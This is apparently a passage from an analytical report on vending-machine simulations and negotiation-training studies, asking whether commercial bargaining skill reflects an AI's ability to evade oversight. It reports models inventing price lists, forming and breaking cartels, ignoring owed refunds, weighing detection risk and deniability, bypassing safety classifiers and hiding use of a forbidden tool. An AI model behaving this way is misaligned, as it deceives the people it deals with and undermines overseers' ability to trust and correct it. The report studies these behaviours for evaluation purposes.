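Comparing two successive models from one developer removes some of these complications. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, six weeks after Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did better than the old one on nearly all the company's capability tests. Tech Jacks Solutions' *When AI Models Claim Benchmark Leadership* notes that Opus 4.8 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 61.4, a gain of 4.1 points, and thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* relays a rise from 64.3 to 69.2 on a demanding programming test.

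Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench 2 than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership", more than GPT-5.5 typically has in the bank at the end of the year. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained, and often left the machine mostly empty. In the arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price even after sales had stopped, reasoning that this was "premium positioning".

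Purchase price has a large effect on profit. If a can sells for $2.50 (the prices here are invented), a model that buys it for $1 makes $1.50, while a model that buys it for $2 makes 50 cents, a third as much. The first model also has more cash for its next order, so its lead grows.

Being cheated and overpaying look like failures of strategy, because the buyer has misjudged whether the seller is honest or how far it would lower its price. Keeping a high price after sales have stopped is also a strategic mistake, but about customers. Letting the machine run empty is more a failure of routine restocking.

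But Andon Labs also found a cause that has little to do with strategy. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run reaches that limit, the software condenses what has happened so far, a step Andon Labs calls compaction, and details get lost. At the "Max" reasoning-effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it went through more than twice as many compactions. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times in a run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, some with nearly identical names.

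Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its effort setting from "Max" to "High". The company hypothesizes that the model remembered more because it thought less. This comparison is the most informative result in the post because the model was the same in both conditions, so the improvement cannot have come from greater underlying skill at bargaining or spotting fraud.

Forgetting could also explain some mistakes that look strategic. A buyer who has forgotten last month's price can't tell that this month's is too high, and one who has lost the record of a fraud may pay the same supplier again. So the thirtyfold difference in money lost to fraud doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was thirty times as gullible, or even that gullibility was the main problem.

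Memory doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, however. At "High", Opus 4.8 wrote about as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 had at "Max", but it still earned less. The rest of the gap may not all reflect commercial skill, because Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Andon Labs groups with its tests for robots.

One likely source is a weakness reported in the system card. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where the model acts on its own, including against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read. Anthropic adds that its safeguards close this gap in practice. An email from a crooked wholesaler is a related kind of attack, since it also comes from outside and tries to get the model to act against the people it works for. In a review of the system card, thezvi suggests that the weakness probably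 appeared because Anthropic removed some training on adversarial situations to avoid teaching dishonesty. Anthropic reports that the model became markedly more honest, and Andon Labs found no sign of the deception it had seen in other recent Claude models, though some price-fixing remained.

If that explanation is right, a change meant to improve the model's character also made the model easier for others to cheat. Honesty does not always reduce profit, though, because Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it has one of the two highest balances. The explanation suggests that resistance to manipulation can fall while almost every other ability improves, so a falling balance would be a poor guide to whether a model was becoming less capable overall.

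It is still unclear how much of the drop came from each cause. Researchers could find out by having both models bargain with the same suppliers in episodes too short to reach the memory limit. If Opus 4.8 still paid twice as much, its bargaining would be at fault, but if the difference disappeared, the simulated year would have been measuring memory.

More reasoning doesn't reliably lead to more profit across models either. A run of one simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earns 93% as much as Astra. Opus 5.5 costs $476 a run and earns considerably less than Sol.

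### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs has also let models run actual shops, which allows a rough check on the simulation. According to IntuitionLabs, Andon Labs joined Anthropic in mid-2025 in Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small office shop in San Francisco. The agent, called Claudius, dealt with customers over Slack. In the first phase, Anthropic's staff talked it into discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. In the second phase, it had a newer model, better tools and another AI agent as its chief executive. It mostly stopped losing money, but people could still talk it into bad ideas.

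The *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar arrangement in its newsroom in December 2025, with one agent running the kiosk and another acting as chief executive. People there talked the AI into losing money. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The second agent evidently didn't prevent this.

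In both places the trouble came mainly from customers. The simulation has customers who demand refunds, but its buyers otherwise behave more like a formula. As Fable 5.2 remembered, each product has a reference price and a sensitivity to price changes, so these buyers can't joke with the shopkeeper or invent a sad story to get a free drink. Most of the manipulation in the simulation comes from suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for instance, paid one supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Futurism also relays that the model paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks.

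Models have been too trusting in both settings, which is mild evidence that the simulation is realistic. But Andon Labs put hostile suppliers into Vending-Bench 2 because of what it had seen in real deployments, so the resemblance is partly by design. Better convergent evidence would be several models running comparable real shops and ranking in the same order by profit as in the simulation. The existing shops are too few and too different for that. In August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of various AI companies, with total sales of a little over $14,000 (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). The agents made all the business decisions, but they could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking. Some offices may also have more people who try to fool the agent than others.

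### Resisting manipulation and hiding an aim

A model with a high balance has shown that it can treat suppliers' claims skeptically, compare offers and reject bad ones over a long period. These abilities would also be useful for evading oversight. An overseer may set a trap, such as an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved, and a model that accepts whatever it reads as true would probably fall into it.

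However, the two tasks call for different amounts of suspicion. In the shop, Fable 5.2's habit of seeing traps everywhere led it to turn down discounts on goods that were probably genuine. The same habit would help a model evade an overseer who does set traps. A modest balance could therefore lead evaluators to underestimate a wary model's ability to evade oversight, which is a more dangerous error than overestimating it.

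The balance is even weaker evidence of a model's ability to hide its goal. Vendings and Stuff has told the model to make money, so the model has no reason to conceal that goal from the company. The company also doesn't ask for reports or inspect the accounts during the year.

Andon Labs oversees the models by reading their emails, notes and reasoning after each run, but its findings don't affect the score. It found that GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and GPT-6 Astra didn't, yet their final balances were only about $1,100 apart. The balances don't show which model lied, and they also wouldn't show whether a model had lied and kept it out of its notes.

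Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 lists Vending-Bench 2 among professional tasks and separately covers abilities that could help a model evade safeguards, such as keeping a password secret. According to thezvi, Opus 4.8 still failed at the underhanded tasks, though he adds that a truly underhanded model would look the same. The model was weak at running the shop and apparently weak at evasion too. One model can't show whether the two skills go together, but system cards for many models could supply part of that comparison, which nobody has yet made.

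A low balance is reassuring only if it shows that the model lacks the planning and prediction needed both to run a shop and to evade oversight. That may well have been true of Grok 4.3, whose balance was $35. Fable 5.2's twelfth place is not very reassuring, because the model leads two general indexes and at least part of its shortfall came from caution and poor memory.

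## Lying and price-fixing in simulated shops

In records of Vending-Bench runs, Andon Labs found that some models had invented quotes, fixed prices and ignored customers who were owed refunds. Lying well takes some of the same skill as evading an overseer, so this conduct might be better evidence about evasion than the models' profits are.

Much of the lying and price-fixing took place in Vending-Bench Arena, where AI models run competing vending machines. The models can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in the round of 24 July 2026. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the models used human pseudonyms, which hid which model ran each machine but not the fact that all the competitors were AIs.

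The models could also complain to a management address, the only oversight during the game. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that no complaint led to intervention and that each got the same automated reply, which said the report "may or may not be acted upon".

### An invented price list

Models often misremember prices, so a false figure in an email may not be a lie. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context window (the text it could use at the time) or if the model's reasoning shows it made the figure up on purpose.

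The most elaborate example comes from Claude Opus 5.5, on day 200 of a year it played alone. To get a low price from a new supplier, it decided to understate what it had been paying. In its reasoning, it put the prices it had agreed with its existing wholesaler at about 1.2 times a benchmark, and chose to claim about 0.95 times that benchmark, which is about 21% below the real prices. It listed Coke at $0.95 a can when it had paid roughly $1.20, and Red Bull at $2.00 a can when it had paid roughly $2.53. Opus 5.5 then sent the list to the new supplier as a record of what its previous distributor had charged it for months, although it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks.

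This is a fairly good lie. Opus 5.5 cut every price by the same proportion, so the prices stayed realistic relative to one another, with energy drinks still costing about twice as much as soda. If it had made up each price separately, some would probably have looked odd to a wholesaler. The email also said the distributor had just closed, which would have made the claim hard to check.

Such lies can save the model money. In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a discount. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted price of $1.00, and the new supplier matched it. That saved 35 cents a can, or 26%. Grok 4.7 did something similar for a smaller discount. It asked a wholesaler who charged $2.55 to lower the price to $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that it was already getting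 that price.

Andon Labs' rule is unlikely to count an honest mistake as a lie. It also doesn't depend entirely on a model's reasoning being candid, since a false price counts whenever the model could see the true one. But the rule covers only false statements, so Andon Labs had to report separately that Grok 4.7 kept quiet about duplicate shipments and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. A model that misled suppliers only by leaving things out could have no lies counted under the rule.

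### Cartels and broken promises

Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes the first price-fixing agreement of the July round. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a bottle of water, which cost $1.50 to buy. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

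Some invented sales figures show the temptation to undercut rivals. Suppose three vending machines each sell 30 bottles a day at $2.15, and each bottle costs the operator $1.50. Each operator makes a daily profit of $19.50. An operator who cuts the price by a cent and takes all 90 sales makes $57.60 a day until the others respond. Working this out takes very little strategic skill, though first persuading the two rivals to hold their prices takes somewhat more.

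Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It also sold goods wholesale to its rivals, offering discounts to those that kept their retail prices where it wanted them and threatening a price war against those that refused. The count of broken agreements is hard to interpret because it depends partly on how many agreements each model made. For example, if Opus 5 had made 22 and Sol had made four, both would have broken half of theirs.

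Claude Fable 5 had played five games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in an earlier Arena round. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs then ran more games in a different business simulation, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high.

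Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, while continuing to lie to suppliers and refuse refunds. A single scale of "misconduct" would hide this. Whatever changed between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 removed the cartels and left the invented quotes in place, so the two behaviours don't seem to come from one general willingness to cheat. (The rivals of Opus 5.5 didn't collude either, and a cartel needs at least two members.)

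### Profit beside misconduct

The table shows each model's average balance when it played alone, alongside the conduct Andon Labs reported, some of which occurred in the Arena.

| Model | Balance alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined or proposed cartels in every Arena game |
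| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, formed cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, but did not collude |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a cartel and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, formed cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Lied to a supplier, proposed cartels |
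| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, no deception found |

The honest models included both the most profitable one and one of the least profitable. Among the models that lied, GPT-6 Sol came close to the top and Fable 5 did poorly. Andon Labs calls GPT-6 Sol the first GPT model it has seen lying to suppliers, so GPT-5.6 Sol counts as one that didn't. Among models with a listed balance, the six that lied to suppliers averaged $10,723 and the three that didn't averaged $10,886. With so few models, the averages are this close partly by luck, but the results don't suggest that a model has to lie to do well.

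Within a single contest, too, the models that misbehaved more did not always earn more. TechFeed gives the July balances as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 broke the most agreements and came second, while Kimi K3 broke the fewest and came last. Sol also won despite paying customers $655 in refunds, compared with $8.54 from Opus 5. If both figures are totals for the six games, Opus 5 saved only about $108 a game by ignoring its customers, which is small next to its $7,000 balance.

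Lying may still help a model earn more. Opus 5.5 got its sodas for 35 cents less by lying, and it might have earned even less than $9,235 if it had been honest. But the comparison shows that we can't judge a model's skill by how much it misbehaves. A model may lie often because it hasn't found a better strategy, while an honest one may be finding cheaper suppliers. To learn how much the lies contribute, Andon Labs could forbid them and measure how far each model's balance falls.

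### Thinking about getting caught

Two of Andon Labs' observations come closer to oversight, because they concern what models thought would happen if someone noticed.

In one Arena game, Opus 4.8 received a proposal to coordinate prices and wrote, "is this 'collusion' something I'd get reported for?" It noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour but found no rule against tacit coordination, so it agreed and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Another time it turned a rival down, calling collusion "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that Opus 4.8's refusals to act unethically seemed to come from fear of the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had said it refused because ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

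Opus 4.8 was evidently able to take a possible punishment into account when it planned, which is one ingredient of evading oversight. But it used this ability to check the rules and comply with them as it understood them, and didn't look for a way to collude that nobody could report. This kind of caution makes a model easy to deter, but only while the model believes that someone is watching and will act. In the July round, it took little to undermine that belief. Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, as there was no clear penalty.

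Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Some of what it refused seemed more benign than what it did, so Andon Labs suggested that the model's limits might depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm the act would do. Soft deception and tacit price-fixing are harder to spot than outright fraud. Andon Labs calls its explanation speculative and warns against making too much of one evaluation.

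If the reading were right, it would matter because a model that sorts its options by the chance of detection is already doing part of what evading oversight requires. Another possible explanation is that the model has learned to refuse requests that resemble well-known crimes such as insurance fraud, while a bluff about a competing quote looks more like ordinary haggling. Researchers could test the two explanations by telling Fable 5 that a regulator reads every email between shops but nobody ever checks insurance claims. If detectability sets its limits, it should collude less and become more willing to commit fraud. If it simply refuses recognisable crimes, it should still refuse the fraud.

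Some of Fable 5's reasoning fits the detectability account. The model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* mentions a case in which the model rejected a cartel in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Matching a competitor's price is normally legal, so the refusal may have been sincere. Still, someone who read only the emails would have understood the plan differently from someone who also read the reasoning.

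Fable 5 wrote all this down where Andon Labs, the only party examining its conduct, could read it. Its idea of deniability covered only what a competitor or regulator might see.

### Is it only a game?

The models often identified their environment as a simulation. Fable 5 treated skipping a payment as reasonable because the customers were simulated, and Opus 4.8 tried to guess what punishments the simulation might contain. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged this and said their results are closer to a set of observations than a firm basis for comparing how trustworthy different models are. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can.

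This is a strong objection to predictions about real shops, since a person who bluffs at poker may be scrupulous about tax returns. It is weaker against conclusions about ability, because a model that can write a convincing false price list in a game can presumably write one outside it. Awareness of the test can also make a model more cautious, as it may have done with Fable 5.2, which recognised the test and traded timidly. So we can't assume that the simulation always makes models look worse than they are.

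Others would say that the models were only doing business, since buyers routinely exaggerate their alternatives and the instructions make the bank balance the sole measure of success. In the Arena, the instructions given to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to a web page titled *Andon Labs*. Andon Labs answers part of this objection by distinguishing asking for a low price, which it considers normal, from claiming a price history that doesn't exist. Price-fixing is harder to excuse, and Opus 5 recognised at one point that the practice could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels.

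The objection does show the most important difference between this misconduct and evading oversight, which is that a model that lies to a supplier is helping the shop's owner, at least on a narrow reading of its instructions. TechRepublic concludes that companies should write limits on false claims and price coordination into an agent's instructions. It cites a test of AI managers in which an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. If lying to suppliers also stops when the owner forbids it, then the lying reflects what the model thinks the owner wants, but a model that kept lying and hid it from the owner would be evading oversight.

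Opus 5 came closest to overstepping its task in this sense when it planned to set up a second vending machine, although the rules gave it only one. The accounts of the July round don't mention any attempt to hide the plan.

### Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 5

Anthropic viewed Opus 5 much more favourably. In the system card it published on 24 July, the day of the Arena round, it called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. The audit consisted of about 3,200 sessions covering some 1,600 scenarios. In each session, one AI model set up a situation and probed how Opus 5 behaved, and another scored the transcript on several dozen dimensions. Opus 5 did better overall than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and it cooperated with human misuse less than any other model tested. In September Anthropic described the newer Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression from Opus 5 on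 overall misaligned behaviour.

The same disagreement had come up over Fable 5, which Andon Labs considered a partial step back from Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's sister model, Mythos 5, was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8.

Both assessments can be accurate. The audit averages over a very wide range of situations, most of which don't involve competing for money, and several of its measures concern honesty towards the user rather than towards suppliers or rival shops. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review a near-final draft of the assessment, and Mythos 5 recommended acknowledging the audit's limited coverage of settings with several agents. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable and plans to add such settings. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the more general worry that the evaluators in an earlier assessment of this kind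 came largely from the same family as the model they were judging, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions.

Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 fits the Arena results better than the headline does, because in both settings Opus 5 sometimes broke rules to succeed at a task it had been given. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, it tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and it did so to finish the user's task rather than to pursue an aim of its own. In one case it used a tool that its instructions ruled out and didn't tell the user. Anthropic found no long-term strategic evasion of oversight.

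The system card also assesses ability separately from conduct. It describes Opus 5 as apparently more capable of undermining oversight than Opus 4.8, but less capable than Mythos Preview. Opus 5 also earned far more than Opus 4.8 in the simulated shop, so it ranks above Opus 4.8 on both abilities. But Opus 5 is the stronger model on most things, so general ability could explain both results.

### What the supplier could not see

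The supplier who matched Opus 5.5's invented soda price had seen only an email, but anyone with access to the model's records could have found the real price of $1.35. Grok 4.7 left even clearer evidence, because it wrote in its own notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

The models may have left these traces because they couldn't plan a lie without writing it out, or because they saw no reason to hide anything from an owner who had asked only for profit or from researchers running a game. A successful lie to a supplier shows only that a model can build a consistent false story for a reader who knows very little. This sets a minimum for its ability to deceive, but we don't know how much better it could do against an overseer with access to its records. GPT-6 Astra told no lies, so the simulated shop doesn't establish even a minimum for it.

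## Training models to negotiate: what carries over to other tasks

The shop simulations compare finished models, which differ in many ways besides strategic skill. Training experiments isolate that skill better, because researchers can teach one model a single kind of bargaining and see what else it gets better at. Nobody appears to have tested whether such training also makes a model better at evading oversight, but several groups have tested whether it helps with other strategic tasks. If skill barely carries over from one negotiation to another, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to evasion.

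The most detailed results come from Microsoft Research. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a method they call SocialRL to train a language model separately in six domains, then tested each trained version on all six. The model has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

### Six tasks and their reward

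In the Deal-or-No-Deal domain, two players split books, hats and balls that each values differently. In CaSiNo, two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. In Craigslist and Marketplace, the two sides negotiate the price of a single item. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle salary, holiday, position, workplace and company, with about 10,000 possible contracts. In Calendar, the model looks for a meeting time that suits the person it works for, while the other side prefers different times.

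SocialRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes whatever led to a high reward more likely. The reward here is a single number between 0 and 1 at the end of each negotiation. For a buyer who pays price *p*, it is

*r* = (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*) / (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ)

On Craigslist, *p*ₘₐₓ is the listed price and *p*ₘᵢₙ is the buyer's private target. If a seller lists an item at $275 and the buyer hopes to pay $209, a deal at $242 gets a reward of 0.5. The reward is 0 if the buyer pays full price or the two sides fail to agree, and 1 if the price is at or below the target. In Calendar, the reward depends in the same way on how much the model's principal (the person it represents) likes the chosen time. In the other three domains, the reward rises most steeply around a benchmark deal that is reasonably good for both sides.

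For the two price tasks, the model first learned to imitate example negotiations. On Craigslist, it had learned nothing from reward alone, because it almost never made a low opening offer and so never learned that doing so would earn a higher reward.

### What carried over

Each row of the table shows the model after training in one domain, with its score in that domain in bold. *Out-transfer* is the average change in score from the untrained model across the other five domains.

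| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace | Out-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.174 | – |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | **0.656** | 0.491 | 0.282 | 0.481 | 0.370 | 0.150 | +0.005 |
| CaSiNo | 0.597 | **0.503** | 0.309 | 0.463 | 0.331 | 0.168 | +0.003 |
| Craigslist | 0.564 | 0.494 | **0.583** | 0.447 | 0.266 | 0.491 | +0.050 |
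| Job Interview | 0.610 | 0.511 | 0.328 | **0.594** | 0.373 | 0.161 | +0.026 |
| Calendar | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.167 | 0.311 | **0.540** | 0.172 | −0.060 |
| Marketplace | 0.558 | 0.464 | 0.502 | 0.371 | 0.268 | **0.838** | +0.001 |

Transfer was far greater between the two price tasks, Craigslist and Marketplace, than between any other pair. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Craigslist has the highest out-transfer in the table only because of Marketplace. On the other four tasks, the Craigslist specialist scored an average of 0.017 lower than the untrained model. The Marketplace specialist scored 0.838 on its own task, but training lowered its Job Interview score from 0.479 to 0.371.

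Training on Job Interview helped more widely, improving scores on four of the other five tasks. Training on either of the two division games seems to improve scores on the other slightly, but the gains are no larger than the variation between repeated tests, so they may be noise. Hua and colleagues conclude that training on structurally isolated games does not transfer to other tasks. But training on Calendar, the only scheduling task, roughly halved the Craigslist score.

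Most of the transfer from Craigslist to Marketplace also seems to have come from imitation. A version trained only to copy Craigslist examples scored 0.444 on Marketplace, achieving about 85% of the fully trained specialist's gain.

The tasks may still have more in common than the table shows. When Hua and colleagues trained one model on all six domains in sequence, its Calendar score was 0.621 after the Calendar stage, then rose to 0.733 after CaSiNo and 0.758 after Deal-or-No-Deal, without further scheduling practice. Training on CaSiNo alone had raised the Calendar score by only 0.030. These scores come from a small validation set, but they suggest that what a model gains from a task depends on what it has already learned. After all six stages, the model averaged 0.627 across the domains, about the same as GPT-4.1, while a model trained in a deliberately bad order averaged 0.562.

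### Keeping quiet and holding out

The untrained model negotiated poorly partly because it revealed too much. On Craigslist, 52.7% of its messages as a buyer mentioned its own private target, and on Marketplace, 62% of its opening messages revealed its budget or the most it could pay. It also gave in too early. In the $275 example, it opened at $209 and then paid the full $275. In a CaSiNo game, it asked for all three food packages and dropped to one after a single refusal. Hua and colleagues report that much larger models also abandon contested positions after little resistance. They blame assistant training, which rewards openness and agreeableness.

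After training, the buyer in the $275 example opened at $150, refused an offer of $250 and paid $190. On Marketplace, the average opening offer fell from 96% of the buyer's limit to 36%, and the model almost entirely stopped revealing that limit. Opening low and keeping the limit secret work in both price tasks, which probably explains why training on each helped so much with the other. These tactics are much less useful for finding a meeting time or working out which parts of a contract a recruiter cares about.

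Much of this gain could come from the model becoming less willing to concede, without any improvement in planning. Learning to keep a secret from the other side is more relevant to evasion. So is a habit the model picked up in the Craigslist task, where it cited market prices in 29.6% of its messages after the imitation stage, up from 3.7%. The task supplied no market prices, so the model made some of them up.

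### Predicting the next move

Hua and colleagues also tried to teach the model to think about its counterpart. At each turn, it had to write down what it thought the other side wanted, choose an action, and predict the other side's response. Prompting the model to do this without training it lowered its average score over four negotiation tasks from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on examples that GPT-5.2 wrote in this format raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for examples that contained only the actions.

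Before training, the model identified the other side's preferences about 62% of the time but predicted the other side's next action only about 54% of the time. Training raised accuracy on actions by roughly 30 percentage points and accuracy on preferences to between 63% and 71%. The trained versions that predicted actions better also negotiated better, but accuracy on preferences had little relation to negotiation results.

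That contrast is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy about preferences varied little between versions, and a measure that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. But the untrained model shows that a negotiator can know roughly what the other side wants and still do badly.

A model working against its company would need the same skill, for instance to predict whether an unusual order will lead someone to phone the supplier. It couldn't work this out just from knowing that the company wants low prices. But it would get far less practice at predicting an overseer than at predicting sellers, who react to every message.

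### Better bargains and less honesty

Training for profit can change how honest a model is, even if nobody rewards lying. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to bargain over groceries. Its reward was its share of the gap between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. Trained buyers pushed the price down by 45% of that gap in the setting they had practised, where the seller didn't know the buyer's limit. They also lowered prices, but by less, in three settings with different information.

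GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rated honesty on a scale from 0 to 4. Training lowered the rating by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. The judge could see everyone's true limits, so it may have marked some aggressive offers as misleading. In an example from a version trained in both roles, the messages stayed as bland as before and only the numbers became more extreme. The lower rating therefore shows a change in what the model tends to do, rather than an improvement in its ability to lie.

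The trained buyers also became slightly more trusting when neither side knew the other's limit, by 0.11 on another five-point scale. Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw this in about ten separate training runs. If training had improved a single strategic ability, the buyers should instead have become harder to fool as they got better at bargaining.

Finished models also differ more in honesty than their results suggest. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) collected over 25,000 negotiations between models, using exercises from business-school negotiation courses, and scored lying and rule-following separately from the deals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, while xAI's Grok 4, which also negotiated competitively, had a rate of about 11%. Lying more than the opponent was associated with a larger share of the gains, but only by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard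 deviation increase in relative lying. Lying and profit seemed unrelated in the comparison of a dozen shop balances, but an effect this small could easily go undetected in so few.

How often a model lied also depended on the task. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% in negotiations over several issues and 46.8% in negotiations over price alone, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. A lie rate from one kind of deal is therefore a poor guide to lying even in another kind of deal. The rule-following scores are even less relevant to oversight. Claude Opus 4.5 gave its final answer in the required format only 68.3% of the time. It often failed because it added an explanation to an otherwise correct answer.

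Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 negotiate with business students at the end of a negotiation course. When the only issue was the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains on average. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8%, a lead that could be due to chance. The students had just received coaching for that kind of task, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, they are another reason not to treat success at haggling over price as a measure of negotiating skill in general.

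### Wider transfer in MARSHAL

Training on simple games has carried over much further. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) also used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on tic-tac-toe, a miniature form of poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. They then tested it on Connect Four, a larger poker game and a harder Hanabi. The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7% at the new poker game and 22.9% at the harder Hanabi. It also improved by an average of 3.5 percentage points on maths and science questions when several copies debated the answers.

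Some of the contrast with SocialRL arises because the two papers count different things as a new task. Going from miniature poker to larger poker is more like going from Craigslist to Marketplace than from Craigslist to Job Interview. MARSHAL's training also heavily penalised moves in an invalid format, and a model that stops making invalid moves will do better at any game. But neither point fully explains why training on tic-tac-toe alone improved play at Hanabi, which is cooperative and involves hidden cards.

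The choice of opponent probably matters more. MARSHAL's model played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. Yuan and colleagues also trained versions against a fixed expert. The version trained on tic-tac-toe improved its score at that game from 75 to 88 when moving first, but its score fell from 31 to 20 at Connect Four and from 30 to 12 at the harder Hanabi. The poker version scored zero at every game except the one it had trained on. SocialRL seems to have used counterparts that did not learn alongside the model, which would have let the model exploit their particular habits.

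A negotiation experiment shows the same risk. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers against two GPT models and tested them against a newer GPT model and a Claude model. One small seller, trained with unusually large adjustments at each step, improved mainly against the GPT buyer. The problem isn't inevitable, since *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter negotiator performed well against stronger opponents not used in its training and against hostile ones. This shows transfer to new opponents, but the task was still a two-party negotiation.

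SocialRL also gave one reward for the whole negotiation, whereas MARSHAL tried to estimate how much each turn had contributed. Without that step, the model trained on tic-tac-toe scored 19 instead of 30 on the harder version of Hanabi. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding only the final result can't separate reasoning that would be useful elsewhere from tricks that work in one game. They had GPT-4 rate how abstract the model's reasoning was, and gave less credit for wins that relied on rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen". After training on three games, one of them a negotiation, the model's score on a competition maths exam rose from 10% to 20%, and it also improved at writing code.

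So the narrow transfer in SocialRL may partly reflect the training method, and the tasks may have more in common than the table suggests. Retraining the six specialists through self-play would help settle this.

### From haggling to evasion

The SocialRL results count against the idea that any improvement in commercial bargaining also improves evasion. If practice at haggling makes a model worse at negotiating a job contract, it seems unlikely to make the model much better at hiding an aim from its own company. The results are much weaker evidence about whether a large general model that bargains well can also evade oversight.

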